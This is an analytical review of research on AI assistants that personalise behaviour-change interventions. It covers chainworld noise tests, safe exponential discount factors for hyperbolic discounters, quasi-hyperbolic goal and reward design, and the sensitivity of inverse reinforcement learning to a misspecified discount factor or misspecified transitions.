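Nofshin and colleagues conclude from the grid tests that the distance to the goal matters more than the distance to giving up. The scores support this at both levels. It also fits how the chainworld works, because a threshold is a number of steps from the goal, and an assistant that miscounts those steps helps in the wrong place. They infer that the chainworld remains usable when nobody can model all the reasons for quitting, as long as someone can measure progress accurately. That holds when the goal is one cell out of place, but at four cells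 even an assistant with the correct distance to the goal does no better than the best baseline.

### Does burden matter most?

All methods, including the oracle policy, earn less reward when the burden is noisy. Nofshin and colleagues take this as a sign that modeling burden well is particularly important in tasks that require sustained effort. They suggest giving the assistant information that predicts burden, such as the patient's mood.

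The comparison behind this conclusion is open to doubt because the published settings apply the same noise scale to all rewards, although the rewards differ greatly in size. The mean burden averages 0.6 in magnitude and the mean goal reward averages 10. Low noise of ±0.5 is therefore 83% of a typical burden but 5% of a typical goal reward. High noise of ±2.5 is more than four times a typical burden but a quarter of a typical goal reward.

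To see the effect on behaviour, suppose a patient in the middle of the ranges has a discount factor of 0.5, a burden of −0.6 and a goal reward of 10. Abstaining is worth 0, and the patient plans each day as if that day's parameters were permanent. On an average day, raising the discount factor to 0.8 gets the patient to exercise when up to six steps from the goal. The next table gives this maximum distance for the worst day that each kind of noise can produce.

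| What varies | Worst day, low noise | Exercises with help from | Worst day, high noise | Exercises with help from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reward | 9.5 | 6 steps | 7.5 | 5 steps |
| Discount factor | 0.4 | 5 steps | 0 | 2 steps |
| Burden | −1.1 | 4 steps | −3.1 | 2 steps |

Low noise in the burden disturbs this patient more than high noise in the goal reward. The assistant also scores lower with the burden noise (−14.47) than with the goal reward noise (−6.90). If the goal reward also varied by 83%, it would fall to 1.67 on the worst day, and even with help the patient would exercise only from one step away. The patient could easily be more sensitive to the goal reward than to the burden if both varied by the same proportion, but Nofshin and colleagues did not test this.

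The scale is only part of the explanation. The penalty for lost progress and the reward of having given up are as small as the burden, with average magnitudes of 0.5, and they receive the same noise. Yet at the high noise level the assistant scores −11.01 when the noise is in the penalty for lost progress and −13.38 when it is in the reward of having given up, compared with −35.96 for burden. The scores differ because the patient feels the burden at every session, while the other two rewards arrive only after a skipped session has gone badly.

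There is also some support for ranking burden above the discount factor. In the example, high noise in either one cuts the distance to two steps. But the results differ for a patient with an average discount factor of 0.9. On the worst day for patience, it falls to 0.4, help raises it to 0.7, and the patient still exercises from five steps away. On the worst day for burden, the same patient exercises from only three steps away, even though help raises the discount factor to its maximum. Noise in the burden therefore also affects people who are normally patient. The discount factor also has a ceiling, so noise in it gives these people fewer good days to offset the bad ones.

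The experiments give reasonable grounds for taking more care over burden than over the other small rewards, but they do not establish that burden matters more than how much the person values the goal.

### Why the average burden is not enough

A low level of noise in the burden hurts the chainworld assistant but not the baselines. The best baseline scores −14.43, slightly better than in any other low-noise test, while the chainworld assistant scores about 9 points lower than it does with a noisy goal reward. Relying on a fitted model of the patient seems to cause problems here before the task itself becomes too hard.

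One likely cause is that failing to give needed help carries a much larger penalty than intervening unnecessarily. An unnecessary intervention adds a penalty of 0.5. A skipped session leads the patient to give up with a probability of about 0.3, and giving up carries a penalty of 50, so the average penalty for a skipped session is about 15. Help is therefore worth giving whenever it has more than about a 1 in 30 chance of turning a skipped session into a completed one. An assistant that plans for the average burden doesn't intervene where an average patient would manage alone. But if one day in ten is bad enough to need help, the assistant should help every day, as a crude rule of always intervening does without any information about the patient.

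The assistant searches only burdens from −1 to 0, which adds to the problem. For a patient with a mean burden of −0.6, high noise produces values from −3.1 to 1.9, and only one day in five falls within the search range. On 42% of days the exercises are more unpleasant than the assistant's model allows, and on 38% they are enjoyable. The assistant has to explain these days some other way, for instance by concluding that the patient is impatient or that the intervention does not work.

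Information about mood could help with both problems, because the assistant could then save its interventions for the bad days. The oracle policy's low score doesn't settle whether it would, because the score's meaning depends on what the oracle knows. If the oracle knows each day's burden, better modelling cannot recover what it loses. The difficulty is then that help which lowers the burden by 0.4 is too weak on a day when the burden is −3.1, and stronger help would do more good than a better estimate. If the oracle knows only the average burden, an assistant with daily information could do better than the oracle.

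### Changes that independent noise cannot represent

All the noise in these experiments is independent from step to step, which makes it relatively easy to tolerate. With low noise, a patient's average burden over 20 days will typically be within 0.07 of their true mean, and that mean still applies the next day.

Averaging over the whole record misestimates a parameter's current value when the parameter follows a trend. Suppose a patient's burden rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.8 in magnitude over 100 days as the exercises become tedious. The average is 0.6, which was correct on day 50 but is a quarter too low on day 100. Independent noise cannot produce a trend like this, or two weeks of low mood.

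Habituation, the loss of an intervention's effect with repetition, is also a trend, and Nofshin and colleagues note that it is well documented for digital interventions. The nine noise tests vary every chainworld parameter except the two that describe how strongly the interventions work, so the fiftieth message has the same effect on a simulated patient as the first. This favours a policy of intervening at every step until the person can continue alone. In practice, such a policy might cause the intervention to lose its effect before the patient gets that far.

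The tests also break one assumption at a time, and Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how several errors combine. In real life, errors often occur together. A patient who slept badly may find the exercises harder and also care less about next month. For the patient in the earlier example, the worst low-noise day for the discount factor reduces the distance at which help works from six steps to five, the worst day for burden reduces it to four, and both on the same day reduce it to three.

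The simulated people don't learn, either. A real beginner may expect a shoulder to heal faster than it does and get discouraged, or may find the exercises less unpleasant than expected. In both cases, the person's choices change while the assistant is still fitting a model to their earlier choices.

The results exclude everyone whom even the oracle policy cannot bring to the goal, such as people whose burden is too high for any available help. Nofshin and colleagues report that excluding them reduces noise and does not change the order of the methods. However, it makes the absolute scores higher than they would be in use, because a real assistant cannot exclude these people in advance. It has to identify them from a few days of behaviour, and until then it may give help that achieves nothing or bother someone who would prefer to be left alone.

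### The missing user study

Only a study with real people can show which of these omissions matter. *Leveraging Interpretable Human Models to Personalize AI interventions for Behavior Change* (Nofshin, 2024) described plans for one using a flashcard app, where success would mean that users met their target number of study sessions for the week. This setting suits the method better than the injured shoulder example does. If each week counts as an episode, six episodes take about a month and a half, and a user who misses one weekly target can try again the next week.

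Nofshin reported a language-learning study as ongoing in 2025, but its results do not appear to have come out by late November 2026. CHARM's *Publications*, the list of a Harvard research group whose papers include work by several of Nofshin's co-authors, includes none for 2026. The evidence for the chainworld's robustness therefore still comes entirely from simulated people.

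## Treating a hyperbolic discounter as an exponential one

The chainworld tests varied the patient's discount factor but kept the exponential form, in which every extra day of delay takes the same proportion off a reward's value. In many experiments, people discount hyperbolically instead, so a delay of t days multiplies a reward's value by 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means a more short-sighted person. In an example from *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) with k = 1, the first day of delay halves a reward's value, while the tenth takes off only an eleventh of what remains.

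A hyperbolic model fits a hyperbolic discounter better than an exponential model does, but it is much harder to plan with. In *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) simulated hyperbolic discounters and found that a well-chosen exponential model still led to better help than a hyperbolic one.

### Preference reversal

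*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes a stranger who offers $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million today, but many would wait the extra day if the choice were between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366. This switch is called a preference reversal. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 switches because tomorrow's $1.1 million is worth only $550,000 to them today, while the two distant sums are worth $2,732 and $2,997. An exponential discounter compares 1 with 1.1γ on any date, so they wait in both cases if the discount factor γ is above 0.91 and in neither if it is below. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) cites a 1955 proof by Strotz that exponential discounting is the only form based purely on delay that never leads people to change their plans in this way.

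Hyperbolic discounting can be rational. Suppose a promised reward may fall through at any time. If the risk per day is a known constant λ, the chance that the promise still holds after t days is exp(−λt), which is exponential discounting. If the person is unsure of the risk and their belief about it follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average chance is 1/(1 + kt), which is hyperbolic discounting. Each day the promise survives is evidence that the risk is low, so the person's estimate of the risk falls over time.

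### Why the Bellman equation fails

Standard planning methods rely on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state to today's reward plus γ times the value of tomorrow's state. This works for an exponential discounter because the weight of every later reward is γ times as large from today's point of view as from tomorrow's. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the next three days' rewards have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 from tomorrow's point of view, and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 from today's. Today's weights are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 of tomorrow's, so no single factor converts one set into the other.

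Under hyperbolic discounting, values can also be infinite. A reward of 1 every day is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., a sum that grows without limit. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that a hyperbolic discount function has to fall faster than this to keep such values finite. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only tasks that end.

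A planner can recover a form of the Bellman equation by keeping track of the date and using a different discount factor each day. Moghimi and colleagues do this to find the plan that is best as judged on the first day, but a person may not stick to that plan. *Teaching Precommitted Agents* (Eshwar, 2025) distinguishes precommitted people, who fix a plan at the start and keep to it, from naive people, who plan afresh each day without expecting to change their minds, and sophisticated people, who foresee what their later selves will do and plan around it.

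Fedus and colleagues take a different approach, based on the fact that a hyperbolic discount is a weighted average of exponential ones:

1/(1 + kt) = ∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ, with γ from 0 to 1 and w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1)

When k = 1, all the weights are equal, and the averages of γ, γ² and γ³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. An ordinary planner can therefore solve the problem for many values of γ and average the results.

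The average is exact for a fixed plan, but not when the best plan is chosen separately for each γ, as Moore and colleagues do. Suppose a person with k = 1 is about to reach a fork, where they can get a reward of 0.4 two steps from now or a reward of 1 four steps from now. The reward arrives with the last step, so the two plans are worth 0.4/2 = 0.2 and 1/4 = 0.25. Averaging the best value for each γ gives 0.29, more than either plan is worth, because the larger reward is best when γ is high and the smaller one is best when γ is low.

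The method also produces a single rule for each state, whatever the date. Schultheis and colleagues object that such a rule cannot represent preferences that reverse over time. Moghimi and colleagues compared it with a date-dependent version, which did better in 39 of 50 Atari games.

### Missed and needless interventions

Moore and colleagues study tasks that end either at a goal worth 1, such as completing physical therapy, or at a distractor worth less, such as watching television. As in Nofshin and colleagues' Behavior Model RL framework, the assistant can intervene at any step to make the person more far-sighted for that step, here by lowering k.

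Moore and colleagues judge an exponential model by comparing the assistant policy it produces with the one the correct hyperbolic model would produce. A false negative is an intervention that the correct policy would make but the exponential one does not. A false positive is an intervention that only the exponential policy makes. Moore and colleagues consider false negatives worse, because the person fails to reach the goal, whereas a needless intervention is only annoying.

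Suppose a person with k = 1 is one step from a distractor and three steps from the goal. The person gets the distractor at full value and discounts the goal by two steps, to 1/3 (about 0.333), so they need help only if the distractor is worth more than that. Under an exponential model, the goal is worth γ², which is 0.25 for γ = 0.5, 0.135 for γ = 0.368 and 0.49 for γ = 0.7. The table shows what an assistant using each model does if it expects help to work.

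| Distractor's worth | Person alone chooses | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.368 | γ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | goal | no help | needless help | no help |
| 0.3 | goal | needless help | needless help | no help |
| 0.4 | distractor | needed help | needed help | missed |
| 0.6 | distractor | needed help | needed help | needed help |

### A discount factor that errs on the safe side

Moore and colleagues call an exponential model conservative if the modelled person prefers the distractor wherever the real person does. They prove that an assistant with a conservative model never misses a needed intervention, provided it also assumes that help removes all discounting.

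Such an assistant could have two reasons not to help: it expects the person to choose the goal anyway, or it expects help to fail. The proof rules out the first because a conservative model never predicts that someone who prefers the distractor will choose the goal without help. It rules out the second if help removes all discounting, because the goal then counts at its full value of 1, which is more than any distractor offers.

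The second assumption is necessary. Suppose the distractor is worth 0.4 and the assistant uses γ = 0.5 but assumes that help raises γ only to 0.6. It then values the goal at 0.36 with help, so it concludes that helping is useless and doesn't intervene, even though any help that lowers k below 0.75 would have worked. The proof leaves out a third reason for not helping, which is that the assistant's penalty for intervening might exceed the value of reaching the goal. This matters little when the penalty is small.

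To find out which discount factors are conservative, let the distractor be ℓ steps away and the goal Δ steps further. Moore and colleagues assume that actions have certain results, that there is no burden, and that the person always takes the better option. The model is then conservative if

γ^Δ ≤ (1 + k(ℓ − 1)) / (1 + k(ℓ − 1 + Δ))

The right-hand side is the fraction of a reward's value that remains for the hyperbolic person after the extra Δ steps. In the example it is 1/3, so any γ up to 0.577 is conservative. Setting γ to this limit would also avoid needless help, but the assistant would have to know the distances.

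The assistant doesn't need to know the distances if it uses γ = 1/(1 + k), which Moore and colleagues call the safe discount factor. A hyperbolic discounter is most impatient about the first step of delay, which multiplies a reward's value by 1/(1 + k). Each later step reduces the value by a smaller proportion, so a model that applies the first step's factor to every step never overestimates the person's patience.

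Economists usually choose γ = exp(−k), which replaces the person's uncertain estimate of risk with its mean. This factor is always lower than 1/(1 + k), so it is also conservative but causes more needless interventions. The two factors are nearly equal for patient people (0.905 and 0.909 at k = 0.1) but differ widely for impatient ones (0.007 and 0.167 at k = 5). The table uses k = 1, so its 0.368 column corresponds to exp(−k) and its 0.5 column to 1/(1 + k).

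The safe discount factor is overcautious when both rewards are far away. If the distractor is five steps away and the goal seven, a person with k = 1 ignores any distractor worth less than 0.71, but the safe model predicts that they will give in to anything worth more than 0.25.

Assuming the strongest possible effect also leads to futile help. If an intervention lowers k only from 1 to 0.9, the person in the table still prefers a distractor worth 0.4, but the assistant intervenes anyway. Moore and colleagues show that a larger γ means fewer false positives, but they count only people who would have reached the goal alone, which leaves out cases like this one.

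### The experiments

Moore and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 randomly generated decision problems, five times each. Each problem has 8 to 20 states, two actions, a goal worth 1 and a distractor worth 0.1 to 0.5. The simulated people discount hyperbolically with k between 0.1 and 5, incur a burden of 0.01 to 0.5 at each step, and choose with a little Boltzmann noise. The intervention's strength also varies between them.

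The assistant earns 1 when the person reaches the goal and loses 1 when they reach the distractor. It does not know where the person's actions lead, so it estimates the transition probabilities from what it has seen so far and plans as if the estimates were correct. One step in ten, it decides at random whether to intervene. The experiments run for 100 episodes and compare these methods:

| Method | Discounting in the human model | Assumed effect of help |
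|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | average of 500 exponential models, true k | true effect |
| Safe | γ = 1/(1 + k) | strongest possible |
| Mean risk | γ = exp(−k) | strongest possible |
| Too patient | γ = 1/(1 + k) + 0.2, at most 0.99 | strongest possible |
| Learned | γ fitted to behaviour | fitted to behaviour |
| Always intervene | none | none |

All the exponential methods earned more reward than the hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic model more accurately predicted the values people placed on their options, but its few mistakes led to more missed interventions. Neither taking more samples nor using four other ways of calculating the average closed the gap. The hyperbolic method also needed several orders of magnitude more computing time.

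When Moore and colleagues gave the hyperbolic assistant the true transition probabilities, it earned as much reward as the oracle. Its problem therefore came from combining a hyperbolic model with poor estimates of where actions lead. This result depends partly on the noise in people's choices. When the simulated people always took the better option, the hyperbolic assistant did worse than the oracle even with the true transitions, because small errors in the calculated values could put two options in the wrong order.

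The exponential methods differed much as the theory predicts. The safe and mean-risk models missed the fewest interventions, and the safe model made fewer needless ones. The safe model's advantage grew with k, but the mean-risk model did slightly better for the most patient people. The too-patient model, which uses the 0.7 from the earlier example when k = 1, missed more interventions and earned less reward than the safe model. Always intervening missed nothing, but it had a false positive rate of 0.8, compared with 0.075 for the mean-risk model, and earned little reward.

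Learning γ from behaviour worked worse than fixing it at the safe value, especially in early episodes and when the goal was near. The advantage shrank with more distant goals, because the safe value described people's behaviour less well. Moore and colleagues suggest starting from the safe value and adjusting it as data come in.

### Bias against variance

Moore and colleagues explain the result as a bias-variance tradeoff. The exponential model is systematically wrong (bias). The hyperbolic model has the right form, but its predictions vary more with chance errors in the estimated transitions (variance).

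Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found a similar trade-off for a planner's own discount factor. When a planner estimates transitions from n observations of each action in each state, a factor γ below the true one, γ*, can lead to better decisions. With high probability, the planner's loss is at most

(γ* − γ)R / ((1 − γ*)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) × √(log(C) / 2n)

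Here R is the largest possible reward, and C grows with the number of policies that could be optimal at the chosen γ. The first term is the loss from being too short-sighted, and it disappears as γ approaches γ*. The second term is the loss from estimation error. Its multiplier, 1/(1 − γ)², is 4 at γ = 0.5 and 100 at γ = 0.9, so a low γ can be better when data are scarce. In simulations with 10 states and two actions, Jiang and colleagues confirmed that the best γ was often below the true γ and rose as data accumulated.

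The bound does not apply directly to Moore and colleagues' experiments, because the assistant's own discount factor stays at 0.99 and only the modelled person's discounting changes, but the reasoning is similar. With k = 1, the hyperbolic model weights a reward delayed by five steps at 1/6, while the safe model weights it at 1/32. A mistake about where a long path leads therefore affects the safe model's predictions much less.

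The direction of the bias also helps. Suppose the distractor is worth 0.3 and the goal is four steps away, so a person with k = 1 values the goal at 0.25 and needs help. After a few observations, the assistant wrongly concludes that the goal is three steps away. With the correct hyperbolic model, it estimates that the person values the goal at 0.333 and doesn't help. With the safe model, the same mistake leads it to estimate 0.25, so it helps.

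As in the chainworld tests, the scoring rewards this caution. The assistant scores 2 points less when an episode ends at the distractor instead of the goal, and it loses 0.1 points for an intervention according to the paper's main text, or 0.2 according to the appendix. Helping is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 5% chance of changing the outcome, or 10% using the appendix's figure. Moore and colleagues also start every episode in a state where the oracle would intervene, so missed interventions affect the results more than they would among people who mostly manage alone.

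### An uneven comparison

The hyperbolic assistant knows the true effect of its interventions, while the fixed exponential ones assume the strongest possible effect. Knowing the true effect can do harm when the assistant's estimates of the transitions are poor. Suppose help lowers k from 1 to 0.7. For a person three steps from the goal, help raises the goal's value to 0.417, enough to beat a distractor worth 0.4. If the assistant wrongly puts the goal four steps away, it calculates a value of only 0.323 with help, which is less than the distractor's, and concludes that helping is useless. An assistant that assumes help removes all discounting would value the goal at 1 with help, however many steps it counts.

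The hyperbolic assistant can therefore miss an intervention whether it places the goal too near or too far, while the fixed exponential ones can miss one only by placing it too near. A hyperbolic model that also assumed the strongest effect would show how much of the gap comes from this difference, but Moore and colleagues did not test one. The too-patient model also beat the hyperbolic one without being conservative, which suggests that the assumed effect matters. However, the learned model beat it too without making that assumption, though it can partly compensate for errors in the transitions because it fits both γ and the effect of help to behaviour.

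The experiments also assume that the assistant knows k. If the true k is 1 and the assistant uses 0.5, the supposedly safe discount factor rises to 0.667. The assistant values the goal three steps away at 0.444, which is more than a distractor worth 0.4, so it fails to intervene when it should. An assistant that knows only a range for k can keep the guarantee by using the top of the range, though it will intervene more often than it needs to.

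Moore and colleagues propose estimating k with existing questionnaires about choices between sums of money. The value of k depends on the unit of time, since 0.1 per day is 0.7 per week, and the assistant needs the value for one step of its task. Fedus and colleagues also note that people's discount rates vary with the size of the reward, so a k estimated from choices about money may not apply to exercise.

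The simulated people don't replan, so the experiments leave out preference reversal. Suppose a naive person with k = 1 is three steps from a distractor worth 0.4 and five steps from the goal. They value the distractor at 0.133 and the goal at 0.2, and they set off for the goal. Two steps later they value the distractor at 0.4 and the goal at 0.333, and they switch to the distractor. The safe model predicts the distractor from the start, so the assistant helps when the person would switch, but also twice before that, when they would have kept going toward the goal anyway.

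The conservative condition still covers this person, because it compares the two options separately in each state. It does not cover a sophisticated person, who may never set out because they expect to give in later. They might benefit from a way to commit in advance, such as paying for a course of sessions. An assistant that models them as an exponential discounter would have no reason to offer one, because exponential discounters never expect to change their minds.

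These experiments use only simulated people and small tasks. The results support using a cautious exponential model when the assistant only has to decide whether to intervene, has little data, and a missed intervention is much worse than a needless message. They do not show that the form of discounting is unimportant for other decisions or for reward inference.

### Choosing goals and rewards

The form of discounting matters more when an assistant has to set a goal or schedule rewards. Akagi and Kurashima study this in *Delta Matters* (2026) using quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by βδ^t and leaves an immediate one undiscounted. β is present bias, a single penalty on all delayed rewards, and δ is the long-run discount for each step of delay. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps away have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.57 and 0.51.

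Much of the earlier work fixes δ at 1, so that a reward in five days is worth the same as one in 365 days. Kleinberg and Oren did this in *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) to isolate present bias. Akagi and Kurashima show that this simplification can change both the predicted behaviour and the best intervention.

In their model, a person has T steps to complete an amount of work θ and receives a reward R one step after the deadline if they succeed. Doing an amount x in one step has a cost of x^α, with α above 1, so spreading the work out is cheaper than doing it all at the end. The person is naive and makes a new plan at every step. When the cost is x², the person who is still working at step t leaves this fraction of the remaining work for later:

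p(t) = S / (S + βδ^(T−t+1)), where S = δ + δ² + … + δ^(T−t)

When β and δ both equal 1, the person divides the work equally. Lower values make them postpone more of it. Their total progress after t steps is θ(1 − p(1)p(2)…p(t)), until they finish or give up.

Suppose a person with β = 0.7 and a deliberately steep δ of 0.5 has one unit of work to do over two steps. In the first step, the person plans to do 26% of the work now and the rest later, which is worth starting if the reward is at least 1.48. In the second step, the remaining 74% is an immediate cost, and finishing is worthwhile only if the reward is at least 1.57. With a reward of 1.5, the person does 26% of the work and quits.

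An assistant that fixes δ at 1 can't reproduce both the person's decision to start and their decision to quit, whatever value of β it uses. With the true β, it expects the person to do 41% in the first step and then finish. If it instead fits β to the observed first step, it gets 0.35 and correctly predicts the quitting, but it also expects the person to start for any reward above 0.74, half the reward actually needed.

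An exponential discounter in this model never gives up partway, whatever the value of δ. A quasi-hyperbolic person may give up if β is below a threshold, which Akagi and Kurashima prove exists for every δ. The threshold tends to rise as δ falls. In the two-step example, it is 0.62 when δ is 1 and 0.73 when δ is 0.5. An assistant that fixes δ at 1 will therefore wrongly regard some people as certain to finish what they start.

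The cautious approach of Moore and colleagues still works in this small example. The discount for the first step of delay is βδ = 0.35, and an exponential model with that factor predicts that the person will refuse to start for a reward below 2.12. With a reward of 1.5, the assistant would help needlessly in the first step and correctly in the second.

But caution is less useful for choosing the size of a goal, because a goal can be too low as well as too high. If the designer wants the person to succeed, a smaller δ calls for a lower goal. If the designer cares only about how much work gets done, an unreachable goal can produce more progress, because the person works towards it for a while before giving up. Akagi and Kurashima call the reward for such a goal exploitative and warn that repeated failure can damage people's confidence and trust, and that the most present-biased people may lose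 the most. Exploitative rewards are most effective when β is low and δ is high, so fixing δ at 1 exaggerates how well they work.

The best timing of rewards also depends on δ. For a task of 100 steps with cost x², Akagi and Kurashima find that a small reward at every step is best when δ is 0.6 or less. At higher values of δ, the best interval between rewards first lengthens and then shortens as β rises.

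Akagi and Kurashima compare these results with an earlier continuous-time model that uses true hyperbolic discounting. In that model, exploitative rewards never help, and splitting the reward as finely as possible is always best. They do not know whether the results differ because of the models' different treatments of time or their different discount functions, and they have not tested either model's recommendations on people.

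They argue that δ matters in practice because field studies estimate it at about 0.90 to 0.99, and their best reward schedules change sharply within that range. But δ applies to one step, so its effect depends on how long a step is. A discount of 0.95 per year is 0.99986 per day, which an assistant could safely treat as 1 over a month of daily exercise. If the discount is 0.95 per day, a reward at the end of the month loses almost four fifths of its value, even before accounting for present bias.

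## Inferring what a person wants with the wrong discount factor or transitions

An assistant that only decides when to intervene can do well with a discount factor that is deliberately too low, but reward inference is more sensitive to such errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the assistant's discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong by any amount, the reward it infers is not guaranteed to be close to the person's. Skalse and Abate's earlier work had shown that the inferred reward might not be exactly right, but left open whether a small error in the model would cause only a small error in the reward.

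### When two rewards express the same preferences

Skalse and Abate treat a human model as a function that turns a reward into a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Let g be the function that describes how the person really chooses, f the assistant's model, and R* the person's true reward. The assistant observes the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward R_h that produces the same policy under f. If f differs from g, the model is misspecified, and R_h may differ from R*.

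Skalse and Abate compare the two rewards by how they rank policies, because comparing them number by number would be misleading. Doubling every reward changes no preference, whereas reversing the sign of very small rewards reverses every preference while hardly changing the numbers. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The simplest change is multiplying every reward by the same positive number.

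Another is potential shaping, which adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. The potential Φ can assign any number to each state. In effect, the person receives a bonus of γΦ on entering a state and pays Φ on leaving it one step later. A payment of Φ one step later is worth γΦ now, so the two cancel.

The remaining change, redistribution, moves reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping the expected reward the same. If a session succeeds half the time, adding 1 to the reward for success and subtracting 1 from the reward for failure does not change any policy's value.

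The STARC distance measures how far apart two rewards are, ignoring these changes. Among the versions of each reward that shaping and redistribution can produce, the calculation picks the one with the lowest sum of squares and scales it to length 1. The distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. A constant reward, which expresses no preference, is 0.5 away from every reward that expresses one. The distance also sets upper and lower limits on the worst-case regret from choosing policies by one reward when the other is the true one.

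A model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if every reward R_h that fits the observed behaviour lies within ε of the true reward R*. The full definition also requires f to recover the reward to within ε when f is correct, and to be able to account for every policy g might produce.

### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove that if the person's discount factor differs at all from the assistant's, the assistant's model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, so the guarantee is no better than for an assistant that always infers a constant reward. The theorem covers every model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping. These include optimal choice, Boltzmann-rational choice and maximum causal entropy, in which the person also values keeping their choices random. The only exceptions are tasks in which actions don't affect the next state.

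The reason is that shaping cancels only at the discount factor used to construct it. Suppose the shaping uses γ₁ but someone evaluates the reward with γ₂. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the shaping then adds a total of

Σ γ₂ᵗ [γ₁Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = −Φ(s₀) + (γ₁ − γ₂) Σ γ₂ᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁)

The term −Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy that starts in s₀. The last term is zero if γ₁ equals γ₂. Otherwise it depends on which states the policy visits. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, the last term can outweigh everything else in the reward even when γ₁ − γ₂ is tiny.

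Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a three-state example. In a therapy version, the patient starts in s₀ and can either quit, which leads to the end, or do a session, which leads to s₁. From s₁ the patient can only collect the benefit and finish. Suppose the session has a burden of 1, the benefit is worth 2, quitting is worth 0, and the patient's discount factor is 0.9. Doing the session is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8. An assistant that knows how noisily the patient chooses can work out this value from how often the patient does the session. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9, it needs a session reward r and a benefit b that satisfy r + 0.8b = 0.8. The table shows three solutions, with potentials of 0, 10 and 20 at s₁.

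| Inferred session reward | Inferred benefit | Value of exercising at 0.8 (assumed) | Value of exercising at 0.9 (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.25 | 0.8 | 1.025 |
| 7 | −7.75 | 0.8 | 0.025 |
| 15 | −17.75 | 0.8 | −0.975 |

All three rewards fit the patient's behaviour perfectly. The last describes someone who loves the exercises and dreads their result. At the patient's real discount factor, it ranks quitting above exercising. Because this task has only two routes, the STARC distance from the true reward is 0 in the first two rows and 1 in the last. An assistant that assumes a discount factor of 0.89 can make the same mistake, but only with a potential above 82, compared with about 10 here.

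Evaluating rewards at the assumed discount factor of 0.8 does not restore the guarantee. Two patients whose rewards differ only by shaping at 0.9 behave identically, so the assistant infers the same reward for both. At 0.8, their true rewards may rank policies in opposite orders, which puts them a distance of 1 apart. In that case, the inferred reward is at least 0.5 away from one of them.

### Slightly wrong transition probabilities

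Redistribution causes the same problem when the transition probabilities are wrong. Suppose a session brings progress half the time, but the assistant believes it does so 60% of the time and infers an expected immediate reward of 1. That fits a reward of 1 for either outcome, but it also fits a reward of 11 for progress and −14 for no progress, since 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 14 = 1. At the true rate of one half, the first reward is still worth 1 but the second is worth −1.5, so one wrong probability for one action is enough to remove the guarantee.

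Less extreme rewards can also mislead if the error in the transitions is large. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where a person who tries to step right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move, 3 for one diagonal and 1 for the other, which also averages 1. If leftward moves have the same rewards with the signs reversed, the two functions are indistinguishable on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes where the person intends, the first favours walking right and the second favours walking left.

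Letting rewards depend only on the state and the action would rule out redistribution but leave the difficulty in place, because the expected effect of potential shaping also depends on where actions lead. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains, shaped rewards that produce identical behaviour under one set of transitions can produce different behaviour under another.

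### Errors in how noisily people choose

The Boltzmann model is much more tolerant of errors in the choice rule itself. A patient who values exercising 0.8 more than quitting exercises with probability 0.69 at β = 1. An assistant that assumes β = 2 infers a difference of 0.4. It halves all the patient's rewards, so it still ranks policies correctly.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the exact limits of this tolerance. If the assistant only needs to know the person's best policy, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. For example, it works for a patient who makes the best choice nine times out of ten and otherwise picks at random. If the assistant needs the whole ranking of policies, the only harmless error in the Boltzmann model is a wrong β. A model that assumes perfectly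 optimal choice tolerates no misspecification in either case.

A correct ranking may not be enough for a coaching assistant, which also needs to know the size of the rewards. Suppose a patient values exercising 0.6 less than skipping, and the assistant's β is twice the true one. The assistant infers a gap of 0.3 and expects that lowering the burden by 0.4 will close it, but the patient would still value exercising 0.2 less than skipping.

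### Ruling out implausible rewards

A patient who loves exercising and dreads recovery is implausible, so an assistant could start with a prior that makes such rewards very unlikely. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers several versions of this idea. Assuming that the person's true reward is an ordinary one does not help by itself, because every true reward, however ordinary, has a badly wrong counterpart that fits the same behaviour. The exception is the paper's separate result about small errors in observed behaviour, whose proof relies on rewards close to zero. Giving the assistant a fixed rule for choosing among the rewards that fit is not enough either.

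The guarantee can hold again if both the true reward and the inferred one must come from the same limited set. Skalse and Abate note that if the true reward is in the set with high probability, and the assistant always chooses its inferred reward from the set, then any robustness proved for the set holds with that probability.

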